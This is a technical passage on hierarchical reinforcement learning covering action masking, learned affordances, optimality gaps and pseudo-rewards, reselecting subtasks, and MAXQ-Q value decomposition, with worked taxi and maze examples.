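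Zabounidis and colleagues identified one reason training without masks can fail. A network uses the same weights in many states, so lowering the score of an action in one state tends to lower it in others. Their example is an agent that has to walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training reduces its probability at every step there. By the time the agent first reaches the stairs, it has almost unlearned the action it needs. If $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the total downward pressure before that first visit, the probability of the action there is at most $e^{-K}/n$. With six actions and $K = 5$, this is about one in 900. The actions most at risk are those that are valid in very few states, such as Pickup in the taxi problem. A common remedy is to reward the policy for staying random, which keeps the probability above a minimum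 but also slows learning.

### What a masked agent does not learn

The last column of the table shows the weakness of masks, which is that the agent may not learn to avoid invalid actions itself. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, performance fell on every map. On the 16 by 16 map, the agent picked an invalid unit about 165 times per episode of at most 200 steps, though it still earned far more than the penalized agents.

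This follows from the zero slope. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the same result for a factory scheduling problem and notes that, as a consequence, a valid action that turns out badly loses score, while an invalid one does not.

 The term for this kind of masking in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* is "gradient-free".

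A designer who relies on a mask for safety has to keep it in place after training, which requires knowing which actions are valid at every step. In a simulator, this can be worked out from the rules of the game, but a robot may have only its camera. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid, alongside its main task, while the true masks were still available. They then used the predicted masks in place of the true ones. The agent scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with true ones, a loss of about 2%.

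### Hard masks inside two options

Masks can also differ from one option to the next. Butbaia, Orland and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra*, used such masks to search for a rare mathematical object, a collection of words that each have $d$ distinct letters. Two words are neighbours if they differ in one letter, and the collection's diameter is the greatest distance between any two words. The agent searches for a collection that has a diameter greater than $d$ and meets an algebraic condition called linear presentation. Either property is common, but the combination is extremely rare. Each action adds or removes one word. With seven-letter words from a ten-letter alphabet, there are 120 actions and $2^{120}$ possible collections.

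Butbaia and colleagues first trained ordinary agents and looked at the states their successful searches passed through. Many of these searches went through a simple chain of words, so the researchers defined a hierarchy of two options. The first builds a spine, which is a chain with a large enough diameter, and may take only actions that increase the diameter while keeping the collection connected. The second adds words to the spine until the collection is linearly presented, and may take any action that leaves the diameter greater than $d$.

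The spine option therefore rules out any action that shortens the diameter from $d+2$ to $d+1$, but the other option allows it. Either option can run in some states, and in those states the hierarchy as a whole forbids only the actions that both masks forbid.

The success rate below is the number of solutions found per interaction with the environment. PPO is a standard learning algorithm without a hierarchy.

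| Letters per word | PPO | Best-first search | Two masked options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000002 | 0.020 | 0.108 |
| 5 | none found | 0.0016 | 0.087 |
| 6 | none found | 0.0007 | 0.068 |
| 7 | none found | 0.0004 | 0.032 |

The masks were not the only reason for the method's results, because it also used a network designed for the problem and a hand-written search for the second option, so the agent learned only how to build spines. A comparison with soft penalties tests the spine mask more directly. Butbaia and colleagues replaced the mask with a penalty that grew or shrank during training according to how often the agent broke the rule. The agent learned to obey the rule but found solutions at a much lower rate than with the mask. However, it discovered useful intermediate shapes, such as trees, that the mask rules out.

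Computing the mask took a lot of processing. In the taxi problem, checking a Pickup means comparing two positions. For this mask, the program must calculate how each possible action would change the diameter, and the number of actions grows combinatorially with the size of the problem. Butbaia and colleagues found no way to avoid these checks, so they spread them over several processor cores.

They proved that the second mask leaves a solution within reach if that solution contains the spine and the two ends of the spine are as far apart in the solution as they are along the spine. The agent can then add the missing words one at a time. If the distance between the ends ever fell to $d$ or less, the shortcut would still exist in the finished solution, which contradicts the assumption. So the diameter stays above $d$ throughout, and the mask never blocks these additions. Well under 1% of random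 spines belong to a solution, and the proof does not apply to the rest.

### Learning a mask from data

People who understood the problem wrote both the taxi's rules and the diameter rule. When nobody can write such rules, the agent may be able to learn them. Researchers often call this learning "affordances", a term from psychology for the actions a situation makes possible.

*Possibility Before Utility* (Costales, Iqbal and Sha, 2022) trains an agent to predict which subtasks it could complete next. The method, HAL, needs a signal whenever the agent reaches a milestone, such as obtaining a piece of iron. A subtask counts as possible if the agent can reach its milestone from the current state without reaching another one first. HAL uses the predictions to mask the agent's high-level choices, ruling out subtasks predicted to be impossible.

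If the agent attempts a subtask, such as getting iron, and succeeds, that subtask was possible in every state along the way. Failures are harder to learn from, because the subtask may have been impossible or the agent may not yet have been good enough at it. Early in training, most failures can be due to lack of skill. HAL therefore compares each failure with known successes and discards it if the situations look alike.

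Costales and colleagues tested HAL in Crafting, a simplified version of Minecraft, and in Treasure, in which the agent has to find keys and open doors. In both, HAL learned much faster than the best comparable agent without a mask, and only slightly more slowly than an agent with perfect masks. About 60% of the time, the mask blocked the agent's first choice of subtask. Without the step that discards doubtful failures, HAL blocked too many subtasks that the agent could have completed, and its learning in Treasure became unstable.

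Because the prediction depends on the current state rather than a record of completed subtasks, it can also adjust when an accident undoes a subtask. When items disappeared from the agent's inventory with 1% probability per step, the unmasked agent's success rate fell by half, while HAL eventually did as well as before.

In *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2023) learned a mask from recordings of a robot arm handling objects on a desk with no particular goal. The robot has ten high-level actions, such as grasping or sliding. A network learns how likely each action is in each situation, and the mask removes every action with a probability of 1% or less. People could in principle make these recordings in an hour or two, but in the experiments a script generated them by checking which actions would work.

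The tasks were to move a block to a given place, often by opening doors and drawers first. The masked agent learned as fast as the best alternative on tasks that took an expert planner 14 actions on average, and significantly faster than every alternative on tasks that took 23. It also attempted far fewer infeasible actions, and the rest came from errors in the learned mask. A soft version of the mask, which made unlikely actions rarer without removing them, solved the same tasks but needed more experience, because the network still had to learn values for every action.

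Armengol Urpí and colleagues also proved that if such a mask keeps the best policy's action in every state, the best policy under the mask is also the best without it. This is because a permitted policy behaves the same way, and earns the same reward, with or without the mask. It is hard to know whether a mask meets this condition, because a network that has learned what people often do may remove an action that is rare but essential.

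### Blocking a needed action and admitting a harmful one

A learned mask may block an action the agent needs or allow a harmful one. Raising the probability threshold makes the mask less likely to allow harmful actions but also blocks more of the useful ones.

If a mask wrongly blocks Pickup at Red, the taxi can never collect a passenger there, so it fails in a quarter of all episodes. More training will not help, because the agent never tries the action and the action's score never changes. Small errors also add up over a long task. If a mask has an independent 1% chance of blocking each needed action, it leaves all 23 actions of a plan available only 79% of the time.

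Zabounidis and colleagues note that a mask's mistakes about common actions, such as moving, do little damage, but mistakes about rare and critical actions can make the task impossible. They therefore gave more weight in training to the errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. Without true masks, this weighting worked about twice as well as a standard method that ignored the effect on behaviour.

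Softer masks give the agent a chance to recover when useful actions are wrongly ruled out. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) describes a method that generates a script to list the possible actions and masks out everything else. The method fails if the script omits too many useful actions. With a soft mask, the agent could catch up with an agent that had no mask, but it would need more experience. HAL can also recover because it ignores its own mask for a share of its high-level choices, which falls from 20% early in training to 5%.

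A designer can let the agent occasionally test a learned mask that exists to save time. An unnecessary attempt to mine iron wastes a few steps, and an illegal Pickup brings a 10-point penalty, from which the agent can learn. Such testing is not acceptable for dangerous actions, because a single attempt may do too much harm. A mask learned from play also doesn't distinguish what is possible from what is safe. If the people who made the recordings often slammed the drawer, the mask will allow the robot to slam it too. A ban on dangerous actions therefore needs a rule that holds on every step, including during exploration.

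## Limiting the reward that the hierarchy costs

A hierarchy can reduce an agent's reward for several reasons, each with its own fix. Some fixes also remove a restriction that the designer may have wanted to keep.

### Three standards for the best policy

An optimal policy earns the most reward that any policy can earn when every action is available in every state. Dietterich compares it with two weaker standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all policies that the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of its children. "Best" here counts only the reward that the subtask collects before it ends, plus the pseudo-reward for its end state. Writing $V$ for the expected total reward from the start of the task, we have

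$$V_{\text{recursive}} \le V_{\text{hierarchical}} \le V_{\text{optimal}}$$

The gap on the right has two sources: missing actions and commitment to subtasks. If the designer left West out of Navigate's permitted set, a taxi on the right-hand side of the grid could never reach Red. Commitment reduces reward when circumstances change after the agent has called a subtask, such as when a passenger picks a new destination during the drive. The gap on the left arises because the agent learns each subtask without accounting for what happens after it ends.

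The learning methods for abstract machines and options find a hierarchically optimal policy, so they avoid the gap in reward between recursively and hierarchically optimal policies. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality in MAXQ to keep subtasks reusable.

### The nearest door

The two-room maze from the section on writing hierarchies shows how much this can reduce the reward. Each move subtracts 1 point. The upper door is two moves from the goal and the lower door is six, and the subtask Exit has a pseudo-reward of zero at both doors.

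Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. Exit's reward is −2 for the lower door and −4 for the upper one, so the robot takes the lower door. The total reward for the journey is then −2 − 6 = −8, but it would have been −4 − 2 = −6 through the upper door. The hierarchy allows both policies, so the robot's policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. This loss of reward has no upper limit, because the robot would still take the lower door if it led into a corridor 1,000 moves long.

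Dietterich fixes this by setting each door's pseudo-reward to the value of what follows, which is −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. Within Exit, the upper door then totals −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower door −2 − 6 = −8, so the agent takes the upper door. Only the difference of 4 between the two pseudo-rewards matters here, so 0 and −4 would work equally well. With correct end-state values, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal, and in this maze it is optimal among all policies. Dietterich also requires all primitive actions to be available within the subtask.

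The repair makes Exit less reusable. If the goal moves next to the lower door, the values −2 and −6 send the robot the wrong way. The designer also has to know the values in advance, but they depend on a policy the agent has not yet learned.

### Estimating the end-state values

Dean and Lin proposed a way round this in 1995, which Dietterich summarizes. The program starts with a guessed value for each end state, finds the best policy for every subtask under those guesses, and calculates what the end states are worth under the resulting policies. It then replaces the guesses with the calculated values and solves the subtasks again. In the maze, it would start with zero for both doors, calculate values of −2 and −6, and correct the policy for Exit in the second round.

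Dean and Lin proved that the process converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. The maze is an easy case, because what happens in the right room doesn't depend on Exit. In a building where the robot can pass through the same rooms in different orders, changing one room's policy alters the values at the doors of others, and the program may need many rounds. Each round solves the whole hierarchical problem again, so the method is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

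Parr suggested computing a policy for each subtask under each of a set of pseudo-rewards, chosen so that the agent can come as close as desired to the hierarchically optimal policy. This requires solving a series of optimization problems, which take more computation as the number of states in the subtask grows. Dietterich considers the method quite inefficient and suggests a smaller version, in which the designer writes a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards, and the agent learns which copy to call. For the maze, one copy of Exit could favour the upper door and another the lower.

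### Passing values from parent to child

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, have the calling task supply the end-state values while the agent runs. They split the expected reward from making choice $u$ in state $s$ into three parts:

$$Q(s,u) = Q_r(s,u) + Q_c(s,u) + Q_e(s,u)$$

Suppose the taxi is driving to a passenger and chooses North. $Q_r$ is the reward of −1 for the move, $Q_c$ is the reward for the rest of the drive to the stand, and $Q_e$ is all the reward after the drive ends. MAXQ leaves out $Q_e$, except for what the designer includes in the pseudo-reward. An agent can learn $Q_e$ directly, but $Q_e$ may depend on almost every feature of the environment. In Marthi and colleagues' version of the taxi problem, the taxi goes on to serve other passengers, so $Q_e$ for a single move includes all later fares.

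Their agent instead learns $P_e(s' \mid s,u)$, the probability that the subtask will end in state $s'$. When a parent calls a child, it passes down $V(s')$, the value of each possible end state, and the child calculates

$$Q_e(s,u) = \sum_{s'} P_e(s' \mid s,u)\,V(s')$$

In the maze, Root would pass Exit the values −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. If the robot slipped and left through the lower door 10% of the time when heading for the upper one, the exit value of heading up would be 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−6) = −2.4.

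The agent now has to learn a probability for every possible end state, which could be harder than learning $Q_e$ itself. Marthi and colleagues therefore look for cases in which the agent can ignore part of the calculation. The simplest case is a subtask with only one possible end state. A drive to Red always ends with the taxi at Red and everything else unchanged, so $Q_e$ is the same for every move and cannot affect the choice. This is no longer true if the taxi has a fuel gauge, because a longer route leaves less fuel.

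More generally, the child task needs to consider only features that its choices affect and that matter to its parent task. A taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when choosing where to turn, even though share prices affect the driver's future wealth.

In tests on a 6 by 6 grid with two passengers, an agent that ignored exit values ended with a slightly worse policy. It was too willing to accept generous passengers going to remote places, because it ignored where the taxi would end up. The agent that passed values from parent to child avoided this and learned slightly faster than one that learned $Q_e$ directly. When Marthi and colleagues added traffic that determined a toll, the agent had trouble learning which passengers to choose. Once it could ignore the part of the exit value that its choices did not affect, it learned as quickly as before.

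Dangerous outcomes are harder to simplify. In another version, some squares are cliffs, and driving onto one incurs a large penalty and ends the episode. Because a fall forfeits every later fare, the agent must consider the whole future when choosing between a generous passenger in the mountains and a stingy one on the plain. It can still summarize the outcome by the taxi's position and whether it has fallen. This summary is no longer exact when the map has cliffs and the traffic also changes at every step, because a rising toll may make a fast mountain road worth the risk, so the chance of a fall depends on the traffic. Marthi and colleagues found no exact and compact solution for that case and proposed approximations.

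### When restricting subgoals costs nothing

Some restrictions leave the best achievable reward unchanged. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, a high-level policy gives a low-level policy a new subgoal every $k$ steps, usually a state to reach. If any state can be a subgoal, the high-level policy has very many choices. In *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) limited the choices to subgoals that the agent can reach within $k$ steps. They proved that this restriction loses no reward if the environment is deterministic and the low-level policy always takes a shortest path to its subgoal.

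Suppose $k$ is 5 and the high-level policy would otherwise choose a subgoal 12 moves away. The agent will have reached only the fifth square on the way when the policy next chooses a subgoal. If the policy chooses that fifth square instead, the agent can make the same five moves. The same replacement works at every later choice, so the path and its reward stay the same.

The restriction does not reduce the reward because it removes only different ways of requesting the same moves. For the same reason, it does not make the agent safer. It helps by giving the high-level policy fewer subgoals to explore and letting the low-level policy practise on targets it can reach. The guarantee that no reward is lost does not apply while the low-level policy is still learning to find shortest paths.

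Chance events change the result in two ways. The agent may sometimes reach a subgoal within $k$ steps even if it takes more than $k$ on average, so Zhang and colleagues allow every subgoal that the agent has some chance of reaching in time. Near and distant subgoals are also no longer interchangeable. If a gust carries the agent to the seventh square, it will turn back if its subgoal is the fifth square but keep going if its subgoal is the twelfth. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the loss that depends on the environment's transition probabilities. An important part of this bound is the mismatch between the subgoals that the high-level policy selects and the states that the agent reaches.

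### Reselecting the subtask at every step

The agent in the gust turns back only because it has to finish what it started. Dietterich describes a navigation problem, originally Kaelbling's, in which this kind of commitment can make the route longer. An agent crosses a 10 by 10 grid by travelling between 12 landmarks. One journey takes 18 moves, with 4 to the first landmark, 12 between landmarks and 2 from the last landmark to the goal, although the shortest route takes 10. Kaelbling's agent therefore chooses a new landmark whenever it enters a new region, so it heads towards a series of landmarks without visiting most of them.

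Dietterich extended this to any MAXQ hierarchy. After every primitive action, the agent drops its unfinished calls and returns to Root. It adds up the estimated reward along each available chain of calls, from Root down to a primitive action, and takes the action at the end of the chain with the highest total. On Kaelbling's grid, this saved about one move per journey on average compared with finishing every subtask, and a flat policy saved about one move more.

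Let $V^{\pi}$ be the value of the original hierarchical policy, $V^{\text{once}}$ the estimated value of reselecting now and then carrying on as before, and $V^{\text{always}}$ the value of reselecting at every step. Dietterich's theorem is that in every state

$$V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\text{once}}(s) \le V^{\text{always}}(s)$$

The first inequality holds because the original choice is still among the chains that the agent compares. Dietterich sketches a proof of the second. An agent that reselects at the next step has another opportunity to improve on the original policy, so it should do at least as well. The theorem does not guarantee improvement. A policy may be far from optimal even when no chain in the hierarchy would improve it.

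A second method does guarantee an improvement. For each primitive action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state under the hierarchical policy, then takes the action with the highest total. If the original policy was not optimal, the new one is strictly better in at least one state. This method requires the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent usually lacks. The agent also considers every primitive action in every state, including those outside the permitted sets. Dietterich expects smaller gains from this method because it changes single actions rather than whole subtasks.

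Reselecting also requires the agent to know the value of choices it would normally never consider. A taxi calls Put just after picking up a passenger, so during training it chooses between Putdown and driving mainly at the stands. If it has to make that choice in the middle of a street, its estimate for Putdown is unreliable. Dietterich warns that an agent trained in the ordinary way and then switched to reselecting will do quite badly. In the experiments, the agent instead returned to Root after a number of steps that fell gradually to one while it was still exploring.

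### Execution loss and policy loss

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward that an agent loses by committing to subtasks into two parts. Execution loss is the reward that a trained agent loses by finishing every subtask when it could switch to another partway through. Policy loss is the further reward it loses because it learned to choose subtasks on the assumption that it would have to finish them. Sutton and colleagues had already shown that interrupting options can help, but Liu and Jing say that work identified only the execution loss.

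A small grid world shows how the two differ. A robot has to get around a block of obstacles and loses 1 point per move. The left route takes 12 moves and the right route takes 14. Each route has a corner that, with probability 0.5 each time the robot enters it, carries the robot forward two squares on the left route or eight on the right. Each subtask is to reach a square exactly five moves away, and the robot always has two such squares to choose from.

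| | Finishes each subtask | Reselects at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained for finishing subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| Policy trained for reselecting | −14 | −8 |

A robot that has to finish its subtasks gains nothing from either corner. On the left, its first target is one square past the corner. If the corner carries it two squares, it has to step back to the target before going on, so the journey still takes 12 moves. On the right, the first target is four squares past the corner. If the corner carries it eight squares, it has to walk back four and then return, so the journey still takes 14 moves. The left route is therefore better for this robot, with a return of −12.

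If the same robot may reselect, it can keep going after the left corner carries it past its target. Half the time, it then needs only 10 moves, so its average return is −11. The execution loss is 1 point.

A robot trained for reselecting goes right and reaches the corner in one move. If the corner carries it forward, it is five moves from the goal. If not, it steps out of the corner and back in to try again, which takes two moves. It needs one extra attempt on average, so the journey averages 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves. The policy loss is the difference between −11 and −8, or 3 points. When this robot has to finish its subtasks, its return is −14, which is worse than the return of the robot trained to finish them.

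Liu and Jing proved that, for hierarchies with one level of subtasks below the top task, the four returns always come in the same order as in the example (−8, −11, −12 and −14), though ties are possible in other cases. The result assumes that the subtasks' policies are fixed and that the top-level policy is the best one for each way of running the subtasks.

The robot with a return of −8 does not use subtasks as its designer presumably intended. It uses targets only to set its direction. On the square just past the right corner, for example, it chooses a target behind it, takes one step back, and then chooses again. Because it can go forwards or backwards at every square, it does as well as the best flat policy, and the hierarchy no longer restricts its behaviour in any way that matters.

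### When reselecting makes things worse

Reselecting can lower the reward in deeper hierarchies. Liu and Jing prove that it does not if the hierarchy is compatible and the top task's policy is the best one for the way the agent originally ran its subtasks. They call a hierarchy compatible if it has only two levels, or if the top task can directly call everything that any task below it can call. They also give a counterexample with more levels, in which the agent would do better to continue a low-level task than to start again from the top.

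The following example, which is not theirs, shows how this happens. A robot has to cross a river and then walk to a goal, and it loses 1 point per move. Root calls Cross and then Finish, and Cross calls either Bridge or Ferry. Bridge takes 4 moves from the start, the first of which leads to a junction. Ferry takes only 1 move from the junction, but it takes 10 from the start because its permitted set does not include the path to the junction. The far end of the bridge is 1 move from the goal, and the ferry landing is 20 moves from it.

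Cross minimizes only the moves needed to get over the river. At the start, it selects Bridge. If the robot finishes the subtask, the journey takes 5 moves (4 to cross the river and 1 afterwards). If the robot reselects at every step, Root calls Cross again at the junction. From there, the bridge takes 3 more moves and the ferry takes 1, so Cross selects the ferry. The journey then takes 22 moves (1 to the junction, 1 on the ferry and 20 afterwards).

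This is also a counterexample to Dietterich's theorem as stated. At the junction, the robot adds up the estimated reward for each chain, but its estimate of what follows Cross is based on Cross taking the ferry. The chain through Bridge therefore scores −3 − 20 = −23 and the chain through Ferry scores −1 − 20 = −21. No chain represents the plan the robot was already following, which would have lost 4 more points. The proof sketch does not cover this case. The problem does not arise with one level of subtasks below Root if each subtask follows its own best policy, because continuing a subtask is then the same as calling it again.

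If Root could call Bridge directly, it would do so at the junction, and the robot would finish in 5 moves. But meeting the compatibility condition can require many extra calls. In the taxi hierarchy, Root can call only Get and Put, and it would also need to be able to call Navigate, Pickup, Putdown and all four moves. The permitted sets would then no longer restrict Root's actions, and only guards could.

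The basic taxi problem does not need the condition. Get and Put can each end in only one way from any given state, so reselecting cannot lead the taxi to a worse ending. The designer of a deeper hierarchy should therefore look for subtasks with several possible endings, such as Cross, and either give those endings correct values or let the agent finish the subtask.

### Training an agent to reselect

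An agent that reselects its subtask at every step from the start of training loses one of the main benefits of subtasks. When it follows one subtask for many steps, it reaches places it would rarely find by making a new choice each time, and it sees how the subtask ends. If it keeps switching, much of what happens after a subtask begins results from other subtasks' choices, so the agent learns little about the one it called. In Liu and Jing's tests, agents that reselected from the start learned less effectively.

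They therefore separate how the agent gathers experience from what it learns. Suppose option $\omega$ is running, and an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, where the option stops with probability $\beta$. An agent that expects to finish its options moves its estimate for $\omega$ towards

$$r + \gamma\bigl[(1-\beta)\,V(s',\omega) + \beta \max_{\omega'} V(s',\omega')\bigr]$$

The first term in the bracket is the value of carrying on with $\omega$. An agent that expects to reselect uses the best option in the next state, whether or not $\omega$ has stopped:

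$$r + \gamma \max_{\omega'} V(s',\omega')$$

In the one-stage method, the agent finishes its options while gathering experience but learns from the second formula throughout. The two-stage method first trains the agent in the ordinary way, then fixes the options and trains the high-level policy again, this time with reselecting.

Liu and Jing tested both in the grid of four rooms with option-critic, in which the agent learns its own options. Random events moved the agent either to a neighbouring square ("slip") or to a random square anywhere on the grid ("teleport"). The table gives the average number of steps to the goal (fewer is better) after about 1,000 training episodes, when the probability of an event was one third.

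| Environment | Finishes options | Same policy, reselecting | One-stage training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| Slip, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Teleport, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 | 104.9 |
| Teleport, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

In all twelve settings, reselecting shortened the average journey without further training, and both new training methods shortened it further. In ten of the twelve, switching to one-stage training saved more steps than reselecting alone had. However, results differed greatly between runs. With slip and four options, the ten policies that finished their options took 48.8 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 38.8.

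Results on simulated robots were mixed. Liu and Jing changed only how agents ran after being trained with HAC, a goal-conditioned method. In a four-legged robot's navigation task with random events, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. In the standard version of that task it rose only from 91.7% to 94.0%, and for a robot arm from 73.1% to 76.3%. This fits the theory, because an agent has less reason to change its choice when events go as expected. In a simulated running task, an agent with eight options that continued training with reselecting raised its score from 2,111 to 2,268, while one with two options improved by only half a percent. Both gains are small compared with the standard deviations of 500 to 700 between runs.

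### Learning a flat policy from hierarchical data

A designer can also use the hierarchy only to gather experience. The agent explores by calling subtasks and records each primitive action with the state, the reward and the next state, but not the stack of calls. A separate program then learns a flat policy from these records without interacting further with the environment. It might use least-squares policy iteration, which estimates $Q(s,a)$ as a weighted sum of features and reuses the same records in every iteration.

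The flat policy does not have to finish subtasks or satisfy their local goals, so the designer needs no pseudo-rewards. The flat policy can also earn more reward than the hierarchically optimal policy. Learning it still requires data on what the useful actions do. If every open chain of calls excludes an action in some state, the data contain no evidence about that action in that state.

The quality of the data depends on how the agent chooses among its subtasks. If each subtask acts at random until it ends, long subtasks dominate the records. For example, if a taxi chooses between Pickup and Navigate with equal probability, and a random drive to the stand takes 100 moves, the taxi will record about 100 navigation moves for every Pickup. This imbalance can become arbitrarily large. A better method aims to give every available subtask an equal chance in each state, regardless of how long it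 would run. The agent can come closer to this if each subtask has an extra action that returns control to its parent at any time.

Choosing at random with equal chances at each level of a hierarchy can make some primitive actions more likely than others. If a passenger is waiting at Red and the taxi is elsewhere, Root can call only Get, which then chooses between Pickup and Navigate. Pickup has a probability of 1/2, each of the four moves has 1/8, and Putdown has zero. Half of the taxi's actions are therefore illegal pickups, and it loses an average of 5.5 points per step. A flat agent choosing at random among all six actions would lose only 4. With a guard that allows Pickup only on the passenger's square, the hierarchical agent would lose 1. A hierarchy can therefore reduce the reward earned during data collection if it puts a heavily penalized action near the top without a guard.

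### Which restrictions remain after a repair

Better end-state values leave the permitted sets and the commitment as they were. They change only which of the allowed behaviours the agent prefers.

Reselecting keeps the permitted sets but removes the commitment to finish a subtask, which a designer may have wanted for safety. For example, a delivery robot might have a subtask for crossing a road that ends only at the far kerb. If the robot has to finish the subtask, it will not stop halfway to answer a new order, whereas reselecting at every step may make it turn round in the road, or hesitate there if its estimates for two subtasks are close. In Liu and Jing's framework, each subtask has a rule for when a caller may interrupt it, separate from its termination condition. A designer could therefore let the agent interrupt every subtask except the crossing, and accept the loss of reward when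 finishing the crossing is not the best choice.

Reselecting also makes some guards stricter. In the fuel example from the previous section, Get could call Navigate only with at least five units of fuel, but a drive that began with five could continue with three. An agent that reselects must pass the guard again after every move, so it cannot continue the drive once its fuel falls below five units. This can strand the taxi, because with four units left it cannot call Navigate even if the stand is one square away.

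A flat policy drops both the commitment and the permitted sets. It may therefore choose a forbidden action, even if the agent never tried that action while gathering data. Suppose every move in a maze subtracts 1 point from the reward and the table of values starts at zero. The values of moves that the agent has tried become negative, while the value of a forbidden move stays at zero, so the forbidden move looks like the best choice. A program that estimates values from features may also overestimate the value of an action missing from its data.

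To keep the ban, the designer has to turn the hierarchy into an action mask, which allows an action in a state if at least one open chain of calls can reach it. The program must apply the mask both when the agent acts and when it takes the maximum over next actions during learning. The mask is still looser than the original hierarchy. For example, while a taxi is driving to Red, Navigate does not allow Pickup, but Get does. A mask that depends only on the state therefore has to allow Pickup throughout the drive, unless the designer adds a guard that limits Pickup to the passenger's square.

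## Training the subtasks while ignoring irrelevant parts of the state

MAXQ aims only for recursive optimality, in which each subtask's policy is best only for that subtask, so that the agent can learn a subtask without knowing which task called it. While learning to drive to Red, for example, the agent can ignore where the passenger wants to go. An ordinary Q-table does not allow this because each entry includes the reward for the rest of the task, which depends on the passenger's destination. The agent therefore needs to store each subtask's rewards separately.

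### Splitting a value between levels

When subtask $i$ calls child $a$ in state $s$, Dietterich splits the value of that choice into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent expects to collect before the child ends. $C(i,s,a)$, the completion function, is the reward it expects for finishing $i$ after the child ends. Neither includes reward received after $i$ ends. The child's value splits in the same way, and so on down to the primitive actions, where $V$ is the average immediate reward.

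In the journey to Blue, the taxi starts one square below Red, where the passenger is waiting. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(Red), and Navigate chooses North. The value of the starting state is

$$V(\text{North}) + C(\text{Navigate(Red)}, \text{North}) + C(\text{Get}, \text{Navigate(Red)}) + C(\text{Root}, \text{Get})$$
$$= -1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$$

The move earns −1. It also finishes the drive to Red, so the second term is 0. Get then needs one more action, the Pickup, which earns −1. After Get, the taxi makes seven moves and a Putdown, which together earn −8 + 20 = 12.

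The agent stores only the completion values and the rewards of the primitive actions. To find the value of a state, it compares the totals of all open chains of calls, as it does when reselecting. When the passenger is waiting at another square, it compares five chains, one ending in Pickup and four ending in a move. Dietterich proved that this representation is exact for every policy the hierarchy allows.

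### One pass of the learning algorithm

MAXQ-Q learns these values while the hierarchy runs. Whenever a child ends, its parent updates one completion value. Suppose the child took $N$ steps and left the environment in state $s'$. If all pseudo-rewards are zero, the update is

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N V(i,s')$$

This is Q-learning without the reward term, because the child's reward is already in $V(a,s)$. A primitive action has no completion value, so the agent moves the action's stored reward towards the reward received.

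The starting state is the same, all values are zero, the learning rate is 0.25 and there is no discounting. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(Red), and the taxi goes North. The stored reward for North falls from 0 to −0.25. Navigate has ended, so the completion value for North inside it stays at 0. Get then updates its completion value for Navigate towards the value of the best choice at Red, which is Pickup. Pickup's value is still 0, so the completion value doesn't change yet. The agent calls Pickup, and the stored reward for Pickup falls to −0.25. Get ends, and Root updates its completion value for Get towards the value of calling Put, which is also still 0.

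The first delivery raises the stored reward for Putdown at Blue to 4.75. If the taxi repeats the journey, Put's completion value for Navigate rises on the second trip, and Root's completion value for Get rises on the third. In a flat agent's table, the delivery would not affect the entry for the first of the ten actions until the tenth trip. The effect of the delivery therefore reaches the top of the hierarchy much sooner than it would reach the start of the route in a flat table, although Navigate still has to learn its distances square by square.

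Dietterich speeds this up further by having each child return a list of the states it passed through. If calling Navigate was the right choice at Red, it was also the right choice at every square on the way to Blue, so Put can update its completion value for all of them. Kaelbling's related method updates every subtask that could have made the same move, so a move towards Red also provides evidence about driving to Green, Yellow and Blue. This method works only for subtasks whose children are all primitive actions, because a higher subtask can learn where its children end only by letting them finish.

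### Why pseudo-rewards need their own values

If the agent adds pseudo-rewards to its completion values, it can count the same moves twice. In the two-room maze from the earlier sections, the robot is four moves from the upper door, and the pseudo-reward for that door is −2, the value of the two moves from there to the goal. Exit would return −4 − 2 = −6 to Root. Adding Root's own completion value of −2 for the same two moves would then give −8, although the journey earns −6.

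MAXQ-Q therefore keeps two completion functions. The first, $\tilde{C}$, includes the pseudo-reward, and the agent uses it only inside the subtask to choose actions. The second, $C$, leaves out the pseudo-reward, and the parents use it to work out what the subtask really earns. After a child ends in $s'$, the agent finds the best next choice $a^*$ according to $\tilde{C}$ and updates both:

$$\tilde{C}(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C}(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\bigl[\tilde{R}_i(s') + \tilde{C}(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\bigr]$$

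$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\bigl[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\bigr]$$

The second line uses $a^*$ even if another choice would earn more real reward, because $C$ must describe what the subtask will actually do. In the maze, Exit still goes to the upper door, but Root's estimate now includes −4 for Exit and −2 for the rest.

### What the convergence theorem covers

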